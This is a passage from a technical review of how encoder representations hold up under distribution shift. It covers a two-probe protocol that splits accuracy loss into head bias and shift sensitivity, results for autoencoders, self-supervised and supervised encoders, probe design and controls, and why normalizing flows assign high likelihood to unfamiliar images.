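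### The two-probe protocol

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on codes from an encoder whose weights no longer change. The protocol requires labelled ID data and a smaller set of labelled OOD data:

1. Train the encoder on ID data, freeze it and compute the codes of all the images.
2. Train one probe, cᵢ, on the codes of ID training images.
3. Divide the labelled OOD images into a small training part and a larger test part, and train another probe, cₒ, on the small part.
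4. Test cᵢ on held-out ID images, and test both probes on the OOD test part.

On real datasets, Shi and colleagues trained the OOD probe on 10% of the available OOD test images and tested it on the other 90%. Images from the same patient or place should be kept together in either the probe's training set or its test set, since the probe might otherwise score well by recognising the patient or place.

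This gives three accuracies: accᵢ(cᵢ) for the ID probe on ID images, accₒ(cᵢ) for the same probe on OOD images, and accₒ(cₒ) for the OOD probe on OOD images. The total drop is what a user sees after deploying the ID probe unchanged:

total drop = accᵢ(cᵢ) − accₒ(cᵢ).

Linear head bias is the part of the drop that retraining the probe recovers, and shift sensitivity is the part that remains:

b = accₒ(cₒ) − accₒ(cᵢ), s = accᵢ(cᵢ) − accₒ(cₒ).

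When we add b and s, accₒ(cₒ) cancels and leaves the total drop.

In the earlier example of digits joined to photographs, the plain autoencoder compressed each image from 6,144 numbers to 128. When the task was to identify the photograph, the three accuracies were 99.9%, 50.9% and 81.1%. The drop of 49.0 points therefore consists of 30.2 points of head bias and 18.8 points of shift sensitivity.

An encoder trained with labels had almost the same total drop, 48.4 points, but its OOD probe was right only 51.5% of the time. Its head bias was 0.8 points and its sensitivity 47.6. A linear classifier could read a good deal about the photograph from the autoencoder's code and almost nothing from the supervised encoder's, a difference that the ID probe alone would not have shown. The supervised encoder's head bias was low only because there was little for a new probe to recover.

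Many comparisons train the classifier only on in-distribution data. In *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023) froze six encoders, trained a classifier for each on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and tested them on 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and other damage. Error rates on clean photographs ranged from 24.7% to 33.1%. On damaged ones, the mean corruption error, which measures errors relative to a baseline, ranged from 70.5 to 76.0, compared with 76.7 for a supervised network. These results show how well an unchanged classifier performs on damaged photographs, but not how much of the lost accuracy a new classifier trained on them would have recovered.

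### Results for three types of encoder

Shi and colleagues compared eight algorithms. Four were autoencoders: a plain one, a VAE, a β-VAE and an importance-weighted autoencoder (a VAE trained with several code samples per input). Three were self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL), which use unlabelled images to train an encoder to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same image. The last was ordinary supervised training. None of the encoders was an invertible network.

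They used six datasets. Four were the digits joined to photographs, CdSprites (coloured ovals, hearts and squares), Camelyon17 (images from different hospitals of tissue that may contain a tumour) and FMoW (satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use). The other two were versions of Camelyon17 and FMoW in which they made the hospital or region predict the label during training.

The table gives averages for each type of encoder, in per cent or percentage points. The first two accuracy columns were calculated by adding and subtracting published figures. For FMoW, accuracy is for the worst region.

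| Task and encoder | ID probe, ID images | ID probe, OOD images | OOD probe, OOD images | Head bias | Shift sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CdSprites shape: autoencoders | 100.0 | 33.4 | 52.5 | 19.1 | 47.5 |
| CdSprites shape: self-supervised | 100.0 | 33.4 | 82.7 | 49.3 | 17.3 |
| CdSprites shape: supervised | 100.0 | 33.3 | 44.0 | 10.7 | 56.0 |
| Camelyon17: autoencoders | 86.7 | 55.2 | 86.9 | 31.7 | −0.2 |
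| Camelyon17: self-supervised | 91.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Camelyon17: supervised | 90.3 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| FMoW: autoencoders | 27.8 | 15.5 | 22.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| FMoW: self-supervised | 38.7 | 22.3 | 29.6 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| FMoW: supervised | 73.3 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 6.9 | 37.7 |

In the CdSprites training data, each shape had its own colour, so the ID probes could score 100% by reading colour alone. When the colours were random, all the ID probes fell to chance, which is 33.3% for three shapes. The OOD probes showed large differences between the codes.

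The correlation between shape and colour doesn't seem to cause the autoencoders' low score on shape. When Shi and colleagues weakened that correlation in the training data, a linear probe could read shape perfectly from the codes of the self-supervised and supervised encoders, but the autoencoders' score stayed at around 50%. An autoencoder has to reproduce the shape, so its code may well contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

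On Camelyon17, the OOD probes did about equally well on all three types of code, given that results typically varied by one to four points between runs. With the ID probe, however, the autoencoders averaged 55.2%, compared with roughly 80% for the other two types. The VAE scored 49.1%, no better than chance. An autoencoder was therefore competitive in a new hospital only if that hospital could supply labels.

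Shi and colleagues argue that ID accuracy is a more reliable guide to performance in deployment for unsupervised encoders than for supervised ones. On Camelyon17, that holds only if the user retrains the probe. Without retraining, the autoencoders lose 31.5 points and the supervised encoder loses 10.9.

Colour may explain part of the autoencoders' head bias. Tissue images from different hospitals differ in colour, and the images' colours were randomly changed during training. These changes train a self-supervised encoder to ignore colour, but an autoencoder still has to reproduce it. A probe trained on an autoencoder's codes from the old hospitals could therefore depend on those hospitals' colours.

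The modified datasets gave different rankings. In the most extreme version of Camelyon17, all the benign training images came from two hospitals and the malignant ones from a third. The OOD probes averaged 83.1% on the autoencoders' codes, 80.9% on those of the self-supervised models and 73.4% on those of the supervised models. In the corresponding version of FMoW, the averages were 18.3%, 26.9% and 25.7%, in the same order. Shi and colleagues suspect that autoencoders do badly on satellite images because they spend much of their capacity on fine detail.

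### Why low sensitivity is not enough

An encoder that gives every input the same code has a shift sensitivity of zero. If the task has two equally common classes, both probes are right half the time before and after the shift, so the head bias is zero too. By these two measures the encoder is perfectly robust, although its code contains no information about the input.

The FMoW results show a milder version of this. The autoencoders' sensitivity was 5.0 points and the supervised encoder's was 37.7, yet the supervised code was more accurate after the shift with either probe. Its accuracy fell further because it started higher. The OOD probe's accuracy compared with chance is therefore the first figure to look at. Sensitivity is more useful for comparing codes that were about equally readable before the shift.

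Sensitivity also compares two different sets of images, and the OOD images may be easier to classify. That can make sensitivity negative, as it was for the autoencoders on Camelyon17. On CdSprites, the ID score measured how well the probe could read colour and the OOD score measured how well it could read shape, so their difference doesn't show that any information about shape was lost in the shift.

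The measured sensitivity also depends on how many labels each probe is trained on. Suppose an ID probe trained on 50,000 labels is right 90% of the time, and an OOD probe trained on 500 is right 82% of the time. The sensitivity is 8 points. If an ID probe trained on only 500 labels is right 84% of the time, then 6 of those points are due to the smaller training set and only 2 to the shift. Training an extra ID probe on as many labels as the OOD probe gets therefore helps separate the two effects.

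### Choosing the probe

The choice of probe determines what kind of usable information we measure. A user who will deploy a linear classifier should test with a linear probe, but a low score doesn't show that the information is missing. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li, 2026) reports that on ImageNet, a VAE's codes scored 8.0% with a linear probe and 12.3% with a nonlinear one, while codes learned together with a flow-matching model scored 9.1% and 28.0%. Switching to the nonlinear probe widened the gap between the two models' codes from 1.1 to 15.7 points, even without a shift in the inputs.

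With an invertible network, a nonlinear probe can also be too powerful. Given enough capacity and labels, it could undo the encoder and classify the original image, so its accuracy would be weak evidence of how informative the code is. The same probe should therefore also be trained on raw pixels, with the same number of labels.

A larger code also makes a linear probe more likely to overfit when there are only a few hundred labels. With ten classes, the probe has 1,290 parameters on a code of 128 numbers, but 30,730 on an invertible network's code for a small colour photograph, which has 3,072 numbers. Penalising large weights helps, but the strength of the penalty has to be tuned for each code.

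The predictions of a ridge regression probe depend on the scale of the codes as well as the information in them. Ridge regression penalises squared weights. For a probe with one input, it multiplies the least-squares slope by S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared codes (after subtracting their mean) and λ is the strength of the penalty. If S = 9 and λ = 1, the factor is 0.9. If another encoder outputs the same codes divided by ten, the information is the same, but S is 0.09 and the factor falls to 0.08, so the probe's predictions vary much less across inputs.

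In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fitted linear probes to the codes of a randomly initialised network, which varied much less than those of a trained one. With a fixed regularisation penalty, the probes explained 33% of the variance in the positions of objects in a scene. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, they explained 66%. For the trained network, the same change raised the figure only from 88% to 91%.

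Trying several probe settings adds little computation, because most of the work is running the images through the encoder, which happens only once. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) tries 25 settings for each type of probe in a single pass. A user with few OOD labels should set some aside for choosing the setting, or use cross-validation within the training part, because choosing the setting that does best on the test part would make the code look more readable than it is.

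Simpler classifiers can rank the encoders differently again. *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) compares encoders for microscope images. When the classifier copied the label of the nearest training code, one self-supervised encoder did worse than supervised ones at locating proteins. With a linear probe, the same encoder had the best average OOD score. Its code contained the information, but distances between codes did not reflect it well. The self-supervised encoders were also trained on a larger image collection than the supervised baseline, so the training method may not fully explain their advantage.

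The user must also choose which layer to probe. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) report that the last layers of pretrained vision transformers work well on data similar to the pretraining images, while intermediate layers hold up better as the difference grows. In one test, the last layer still worked well on flowers and small photographs, but intermediate layers were increasingly better on images with changed contrast or speckle noise. If an OOD probe fails on the last layer, earlier layers are worth trying before concluding that the encoder has lost the information.

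#### The labelled OOD data

The OOD probe can pick up spurious correlations too. Shi and colleagues varied the correlation between colour and shape in the data used to train and test the probe, and found that this changed how well the probe predicted shape from an autoencoder's code. If 95% of the new labelled images still show the old correlation, a high score may come mostly from the nuisance factor. The test part should contain enough images that break the correlation, and the user should report accuracy on those separately.

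A small sample may also contain too few examples of each class. On FMoW, 620 labelled images would give only ten per class even if all the classes were equally common. Training the probe on, for example, 100, 300 and 1,000 labels shows whether accuracy is still rising as labels are added. If it is, the head bias measured so far understates what retraining could recover.

### Controls: random encoders and raw pixels

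A linear probe can score highly even when the encoder has learned nothing. A wide network with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and the probe can often combine some of them into the property we want. For suitably smooth properties and random features, Kutluozen and colleagues give a bound on how many features are enough. This number is proportional to the number of properties and inversely proportional to the squared error we allow. In a simulation with two properties, a random network about 100 units wide was enough for almost perfect linear readout.

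A randomly initialised encoder of the same architecture is a good control. Training the probe on raw pixels is another, since it shows how much of the task the probe can solve without an encoder. Shi and colleagues report neither, so we can't tell how much of the autoencoders' 86.9% on Camelyon17 came from training.

Kutluozen and colleagues used both controls. They drew 10,000 scenes with four people and two animals in each of two visual styles, and trained linear probes to predict the figures' positions from the codes of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer. They then applied the probes trained on one style to the other, after subtracting each style's average code. The subtraction requires images in the new style but no labels.

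| Encoder | Correlation, same style | Correlation, other style |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Random weights | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Both encoders lost about the same amount, 0.26 and 0.28. Judged by the drop alone, they would seem almost equally robust, although the pretrained encoder's predictions were still far better. The difference was clearest for the animals, which were small. Their positions remained readable across styles with the pretrained encoder, at an average correlation of about 0.76, while the random encoder's correlations were zero or negative.

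Correlation ignores errors of scale, so these figures overstate how usable the transferred probes were. With a different set of features from the same encoder, the correlations were 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other, but the predictions could be far worse than always guessing the average position. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new style's data, the probes explained 16% and 31% of the variance. A user who needs actual positions, not just their order, would need some labels from the new style.

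The advantage over random weights also depended on the architecture. Probes on a random ResNet-50 explained 95% of the variance in position within a style, slightly more than probes on the pretrained one (93%), and they transferred better between styles (0.46 against 0.27). Kutluozen and colleagues leave this network out of their counts because the random version's normalisation layers had never been adjusted to data. Of the six transformers, only CLIP, which was trained on image-caption pairs, showed almost no gain in transfer over its random version (0.34 against 0.31).

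Within a single style of simple drawing, a linear probe on the raw pixels of 32 by 32 images explained 99.5% of the variance in position, more than a probe on the codes of any encoder in the comparison. On realistic computer-rendered images of a robot arm and objects, pixels explained 64% and DINOv3's codes 85%. Position in a simple drawing is evidently easy to read from pixels, so a high score there doesn't show that an encoder has made it more readable. Comparing against raw pixels is especially important for an invertible network, because raw pixels have the same invertibility guarantee.

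Kutluozen and colleagues also recommend running the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the code's variance the relevant properties explain. Suppose a code contains 100 numbers with equal variance, where one is the label and the other 99 are unrelated to it. A linear probe can read the label perfectly, even though the label accounts for only 1% of the code's variance. If a shift changes the other 99 numbers, even small weights on them could disturb the probe's prediction. In the scenes, position explained 19% of the variance in DINOv3's codes and 2% in those of its random version, but it also explained 17% in raw pixels, so a high value doesn't prove learning either.

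### Where the ranking stands

Shi and colleagues trained their encoders on the ID data of each dataset, but many users now start with an encoder pretrained on a much larger collection. Pretraining can matter more than the type of objective. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares four architectures with and without pretraining. On average, pretraining raised accuracy from 25.3% to 47.8% on FMoW and from 77.7% to 86.7% on Camelyon17. The test set-up differed from that of Shi and colleagues, but both gains are larger than the gaps they found between the three types of encoder with an OOD probe.

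A newer type of autoencoder, the masked autoencoder, receives only part of an image, often a quarter, and learns to reconstruct the rest. Because it can't copy the missing pixels, it has to learn how the parts of an image relate to each other. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) found that the codes of different classes became increasingly separate in the later layers, before the encoder had seen any labels. They also report that classification remained stable over a wide range of blur and occlusion.

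*CNS-Bench* (2025) directly compares models on images, made by a generative model, that show objects in snow or in a cartoon style. Accuracy fell by an average of 5 percentage points for a masked autoencoder, 7 for a supervised transformer and 10.6 for a classifier based on a diffusion model. Self-supervised pretraining generally improved robustness more than adding labelled training data did.

Both of these robustness results come from masked autoencoders fine-tuned with labels. Fine-tuning can discard information or make it easier to read, so the results don't show how well a probe would read the original frozen code. They are relevant to a user who plans to fine-tune, but they don't replace the two-probe test.

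Related work suggests that a code can be readable without retaining much of the image. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the codes of hidden image regions rather than reconstructing their pixels. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) compares eight ways of choosing those regions. Linear-probe accuracy averaged 43.1% for the four whose hidden regions were easiest to recover from the rest of the image, and 62.4% for the other four. Accuracy tended to rise as the regions became harder to recover, while the image's pixels became harder to reconstruct from the code. With one kind of mask, made of strips, the code lost pixel content without any gain in accuracy, so discarding detail is not enough by itself. The comparison didn't involve a distribution shift.

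On the available evidence, self-supervised encoders that don't reconstruct pixels have the best overall record with frozen codes. They beat the autoencoders in the table on all three tasks with the OOD probe, although their lead on Camelyon17 was small, and it reversed when hospital and label were correlated. Plain autoencoders are a reasonable choice for data like the tissue images if labels from the new setting are available, but a poor one for varied scenes like those in FMoW. Masked autoencoders may do better, but none of these newer studies tests their frozen codes with both an ID and an OOD probe.

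## What invertible codes contain on unfamiliar images

Shi and colleagues probed no invertible encoders, so their results don't show how readable an invertible code is after a shift. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined individual layers of RealNVP and Glow, two invertible flows built from affine coupling layers. They concluded that these flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, rather than what an image shows.

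### How coupling layers treat an unfamiliar image

In the version they studied, an affine layer uses one part of the image, x₁, to shift and then scale the rest, x₂:

(x₂ + t(x₁)) × exp(s(x₁)).

A large s increases the determinant term, but it also magnifies whatever remains of x₂ after the shift, which lowers the density of the code. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only where −t(x₁) is close to x₂, that is, where the layer can predict the pixels in x₂ from those in x₁. In effect, maximizing the likelihood trains each layer to fill in missing pixels.

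In many layers, x₁ and x₂ alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so every missing pixel has visible neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the outputs of s and t as images for a small RealNVP trained on pictures of clothing. The flow predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well, as it did for clothing. The scale was largest in areas of uniform colour, where, for example, a pixel surrounded by black pixels is almost certainly black. That rule works for digits even if the flow was not trained on them.

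Kirichenko and colleagues then stopped the flow from relying on neighbouring pixels, using three layers that each had to predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, but the second and third made almost perfect predictions, even for digits. A network trained only on clothing could not guess the top of a digit from its bottom, but the first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. They suspect that ordinary flows also pass information between layers in this way.

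The resulting codes still resemble the images. Each number in the code corresponds to a position in the image, and the edges of an unfamiliar digit are visible in its code, especially when the codes of 40 copies with different pixel noise are averaged. In another test, the researchers used a flow trained on faces to encode house numbers and ordinary photographs. In each code, they put random numbers in the positions corresponding to a small square at the centre of the image, then inverted the result. The images were almost unchanged outside the square, but inside it the flow generated a face. The flow had evidently learned something about faces, but it still encoded other images accurately.

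### Why unfamiliar images can get a higher likelihood

A RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave house numbers such high likelihoods that the AUROC for detecting them as unfamiliar was 0.06, far below chance. When a flow was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.98.

The way coupling layers work suggests why an invertible network can give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the images it was trained on. Suppose a layer's predictions are typically off by 0.1 on the training images, so it learns to multiply the error by 10. The resulting code numbers have a typical size of 1, and under a normal density each lowers the log-likelihood by ½ × 1² = 0.5 nats. On a smoother image the predictions are off by only 0.02, so the code numbers are about 0.2 and each lowers the log-likelihood by 0.02 nats. The smoother image's log-likelihood is therefore higher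 by 0.48 nats per predicted number, or 720 nats over 1,500 of them. Images of house numbers often have large areas of a single colour, which raises their likelihood in this way.

Coupling layers are not the only cause. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) tested five flow architectures, including Residual Flow, which has no coupling layers. Some CIFAR-10 images were simplified by averaging blocks of pixels, and others were made more complex by adding noise. In all five flows, simpler images had higher-density codes. The paper also reports signs of the same effect in PixelCNN++, which predicts an image piece by piece.

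Even a perfect model can behave this way. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity for a model p, familiar data P and unfamiliar data Q:

average log p on P − average log p on Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

Entropy H is low when images are simple and predictable. Even if the model fits the familiar data perfectly, so that KL(P‖p) is zero, the unfamiliar data get a higher average likelihood if their entropy is lower than the familiar data's by more than KL(Q‖p). When Kim and Yoon added faint noise to images of house numbers, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 detected them as unfamiliar almost perfectly, although the noise had not changed what the images showed.

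Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that flows are flexible enough to tell datasets apart. They trained a flow to give CIFAR-10 a high likelihood and faces a low one, and it did, but it gave house numbers a likelihood similar to that of CIFAR-10. Limiting the capacity of the networks that compute s and t helped a flow trained on clothing to rank digits below clothing. With the same change, a flow trained on faces still ranked house numbers slightly above faces. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still gives high likelihoods on unfamiliar images as the reason why flows do worse at OOD detection than dedicated discriminative models.

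A high likelihood is therefore no evidence that the flow was trained on similar images. The code's distance from the origin is not a reliable sign either. Osada and colleagues found that the codes of CIFAR-10 images and of house-number images both lie about 55.4 from the origin, as expected for 3,072 standard normal numbers.

### What this means for a classifier

These findings partly support the conjecture of Kehrenberg and colleagues. Rules about neighbouring pixels apply to most natural images, so a flow trained on letters and clothing can probably encode digits without mixing them up. The edges visible in the codes suggest that they preserve a digit's shape.

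But if the flow encodes all images by the same general rules, its code may contain little information about what they show. A classifier would receive something like an outline of the digit mixed with magnified pixel noise. Learning to distinguish a 3 from an 8 may be no easier with this code than with raw pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues did not train classifiers on the codes, so this is an inference from how the codes look.

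Training for likelihood also does little to make classes easy to read from a flow's code, even if the flow receives the class label during training. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2021), a flow trained on ImageNet needed 2.59 bits for each of the 150,528 numbers in an image, or about 390,000 bits in total. Knowing which of 1,000 classes the image belongs to can reduce that total by at most 10 bits on average.

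### Invertible classifiers on ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues dealt with this by giving the labels more weight. Their network maps images to a code in which each class has its own centre, surrounded by a normal distribution. The loss is

L_X + β × L_Y,

where L_X rewards codes that fit this arrangement of classes, much like the usual likelihood, and L_Y rewards codes that lie near the correct centre. At β = 0 the network is an ordinary flow, and a large β makes it mainly a classifier. They call it a generative classifier because it models how likely an image is under each class.

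The determinant is the same for every class, so if the classes are equally common, the network picks the nearest centre. The boundary between any two classes is flat, which makes this a linear classifier on the invertible code. A thousand centres span at most 999 dimensions, so at least 149,529 directions in the code have no effect on the prediction.

The researchers matched the invertible network to a ResNet-50 as closely as they could, replacing pooling with invertible transforms. It needed about twice the parameters and computation. They then tested both networks on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow.

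| Network | Accuracy, clean images | Mean corruption error | Relative corruption error | AUROC, detecting corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible, β = 0 | – | – | – | 0.78 |
| Invertible, β = 1 | 67.3% | 98.5 | 116 | 0.68 |
| Invertible, β = 2 | 71.7% | 92.5 | 119 | 0.74 |
| Invertible, β = 8 | 74.6% | 86.8 | 117 | 0.66 |
| Invertible, β = 32 | 76.2% | 83.1 | 113 | 0.56 |
| Invertible, L_Y only | 76.3% | 83.4 | 114 | 0.44 |
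| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 78.2 | 109 | – |

The accuracies show that a linear classifier can classify accurately from an invertible code if training shapes the code for that purpose. But earlier claims that generative classifiers generalise better under dataset shift did not hold here. The ResNet had the lowest corruption error. It also did best on the relative measure, which counts only the damage done by the corruption, so higher accuracy on clean images does not fully explain its lead.

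The row with L_Y only is the closest to a test of invertibility itself, since that network and the ResNet were both trained only to classify. The invertible network was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet on clean images, and its corruption error was 5.2 points higher. Mackowiak and colleagues did not train a second classifier on the codes of corrupted images, so the head bias is unknown.

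The likelihood helped detect some kinds of image corruption. Mackowiak and colleagues flagged images whose likelihood was unusually high or unusually low, which partly avoids the problem with simple images. At β = 2, their preferred setting, the AUROC was about 0.95 or higher for noise, fog and changed contrast, but below chance for snow (0.31), frost (0.43) and changed brightness (0.44). The networks' predictions also became less certain on corrupted images than the ResNet's did, and a standard adversarial attack had to change images about twice as much to fool them as to fool the ResNet.

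Other kinds of generative classifier have since done better under shift. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports higher accuracy than discriminative baselines on shifted data or the worst-performing group in all five of its benchmarks, but it uses diffusion and autoregressive models, not invertible networks. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) did not find the same level of robustness in an autoregressive image model as others had reported for diffusion models. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the type of model, and these results don't show that invertible codes have it.

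### Codes and features of transformer flows

Transformer flows such as TarFlow generate much better images than RealNVP or Glow, but their codes can still be hard to interpret. In *The Coupling Within*, Berthelot, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured distances between TarFlow codes of small ImageNet pictures, scaled so that unrelated codes are 1 apart. They added faint noise to the images, as in training. Two copies of the same image with different noise were 0.05 apart as inputs, but their codes were 0.85 apart. Different images with the *same* noise had closer codes, 0.57 apart.

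Noise probably makes up much of the code because neighbouring pixels predict most of an image, leaving a remainder that is largely noise, and the flow scales this remainder up to match a standard normal. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest code could therefore easily be misled. A linear classifier might do better, since it can combine many numbers and average out some of the noise.

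For larger images, Berthelot and colleagues trained the flow on a VAE's codes instead of pixels. At the same noise level, the flow's codes for noisy copies of one image were 0.37 apart, and its codes for different images were 0.97 apart. Copies were farther apart than different images only after the researchers added much more noise. How strongly noise dominates a flow's code therefore depends on the flow's input.

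#### Aligning a flow with a pretrained encoder

In *Flowing Backwards*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make the features inside TarFlow more useful for classification. They passed these features through a small network and added a loss that encourages the output to resemble the features of DINOv2, a pretrained self-supervised encoder. They applied this loss while running the flow backwards, from code to image, so it mainly shaped how the flow generates images.

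The flow takes a class label as an additional input, so its accuracy can be measured without a new classifier. It is given an equal mixture of all 1,000 labels, and its prediction is the label whose weight, if increased, would raise the image's likelihood fastest. Accuracy measured this way roughly matched that of the best linear probe trained on an individual layer.

| ImageNet images | Accuracy, ordinary flow | Accuracy, aligned flow |
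|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 39.97% | 57.02% |
| 256 × 256 pixels, encoded by a VAE | 40.22% | 56.24% |

The ordinary flow on VAE codes had reached 45.97% accuracy earlier in training. Its accuracy then fell by almost six percentage points while its generated images improved. At least in this case, training longer for likelihood made the classes harder to recognise.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of pretrained encoder. In a shorter training run, alignment with DINOv2 raised accuracy from 37.4% to 57.4%, while alignment with a masked autoencoder left it at 37.6% and CLIP raised it only to 39.0%. Aligning the two blocks closest to the image gave the best classification accuracy, up to 61.6%, but made the generated images slightly worse.

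These gains don't show that the flow's final code became more readable, because the aligned features come from inside the transformers that compute the scales and shifts. Those transformers need not be invertible, so a classifier that reads these features has no guarantee that they keep all the information in the image. Chen, Xu and colleagues also tested only on ordinary ImageNet images, so it is unclear how well the gains would hold on out-of-distribution images. Someone who only needs readable features could use DINOv2 directly.

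### Flows built on another encoder's code

Many recent flows take the code of a pretrained encoder as input, partly because the code is smaller than the image and can supply information about content that flows rarely learn from pixels. The VAE that Chen, Xu and colleagues used reduces a 256 by 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP on codes from EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Each code has 1,792 numbers, compared with 3,072 in the original image. This RealNVP was much better at detecting unfamiliar images than one trained on the images themselves.

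| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, flow on pixels | AUROC, flow on EfficientNet codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | House numbers | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.56 | 1.00 |

In *Constructing Fair Latent Space for Intersection of Fairness and Explainability*, Joo, Han and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to separate a label from a nuisance factor. They froze a pretrained diffusion autoencoder and trained a Glow network on its codes, with one part of the output for the label and another for the nuisance factor. They chose codes over pixels partly to avoid the numerical failures that flows can have on unfamiliar images.

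On photographs of faces labelled as attractive or not, adding the invertible network with the fairness losses reduced the fairness gap between men and women from 51.2 to 25.5 percentage points. Accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 52.9% to 70.4%, while average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.2%. Adding the network without those losses raised the worst-off group's accuracy to 60.9% and the average to 79.4%. An invertible network can't add information, so it must have made the information already in the code easier for the one-layer classifier to use.

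By the same argument, the flow can't restore anything that the first encoder lost. If f is the first encoder and F the flow, then

I(y; F(f(x))) = I(y; f(x)) ≤ I(y; x).

For example, the earlier one-number autoencoder gives (1, 0) and (1, 3) the same code, 1. A flow that doubles this code turns it into 2. The flow's inverse correctly returns 1, but the two inputs still share a code. Joo and colleagues acknowledge that their average accuracy depends on the pretrained model.

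In *SRC-Flow*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured such a loss on familiar images. They trained a second network to compress DINOv2 features, which have 768 numbers per image patch, before passing them to a flow. To see what the compression removed, they decoded the compressed features back into images and ran a fixed classifier on those images. The table also shows the reconstruction FID, which compares the overall statistics of reconstructed and real images (lower is better).

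| Numbers per patch | Reconstruction FID | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (uncompressed) | 0.57 | 82.6% |
| 128 | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| 32 | 0.62 | 69.1% |
| 16 | 0.64 | 47.3% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 20.7% |

The code has 32 numbers because that size gave the best generated images. At that size, the classifier's accuracy falls by 13.5 percentage points, although little seems to be lost by the usual measures. The FID barely changes, and a standard linear compression to 32 numbers would retain 99% of the variance in the features.

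Collision tests on a stacked encoder should compare the original images with the final codes. A round trip through the flow alone would miss any collisions in the first encoder, so the round trip should start and end with the image.

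## Transfer between datasets that share a nuisance factor

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Kehrenberg and colleagues gave an autoencoder and an invertible network the same unfamiliar images and compared how well a classifier could use the resulting encodings, which none of the studies described so far did. They wanted to know whether an encoder that has learned to remove colour from one kind of image can also remove it from another.

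### The two models

The autoencoder is a conditional VAE (cVAE), and the invertible network is a conditional flow (cFlow). Both learn from the representative set, which has colour labels but no digit labels, and must produce an encoding whose kept part, z_u, doesn't reveal the colour.

The cVAE's encoder outputs only z_u. Its decoder receives z_u together with the colour label s, written as ten numbers of which one is 1 and the others are 0. Because the decoder gets the colour separately, z_u only needs to describe the rest of the image. The cFlow splits its code into z_u and a removed part, z_b, which can absorb the colour. The losses are:

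cVAE loss = reconstruction error + β × KL divergence − λ × adversary's loss

cFlow loss = −log p(x) − λ × adversary's loss.

The adversary predicts s from z_u. Its loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct colour. If the ten colours are equally common, this loss is log 10, or 2.30 nats, when the adversary can only guess, and near zero when it always identifies the colour. The minus sign means the encoder is trained to increase the adversary's loss, and λ sets the weight of this term.

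A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets both train at the same time. It passes the code to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient that returns to the encoder. A single training step therefore updates the adversary to predict the colour better and the encoder to make the colour harder to predict.

After this first stage, the researchers turn the labelled images into null-samples and train an ordinary convolutional network to classify them. To make a null-sample, they either set the cFlow's z_b to zero before inverting the network or give the cVAE's decoder ten zeros in place of the colour label. The labelled images are biased because each digit class has its own colour, but the test images have random colours.

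Each image's colour comes from a normal distribution around its class's average colour, with a standard deviation σ between 0 and 0.05. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a larger σ as a weaker bias, because the colours of different classes begin to overlap. But if σ is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the colours, the overlap is tiny. Blue and navy, one of the closest pairs, are 0.5 apart, so even at σ = 0.05 the midpoint between them is five standard deviations from either. Colour would still identify the class of almost every training image, although a varying colour may be harder for a classifier to use than a fixed one.

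### Results without transfer

In the main experiment on coloured digits, the representative set also consisted of digits, so the encoders had seen similar shapes before. Both models removed almost all visible colour. The cVAE was slightly more accurate than the cFlow at low σ, but its accuracy fell as σ rose, while the cFlow's stayed about the same.

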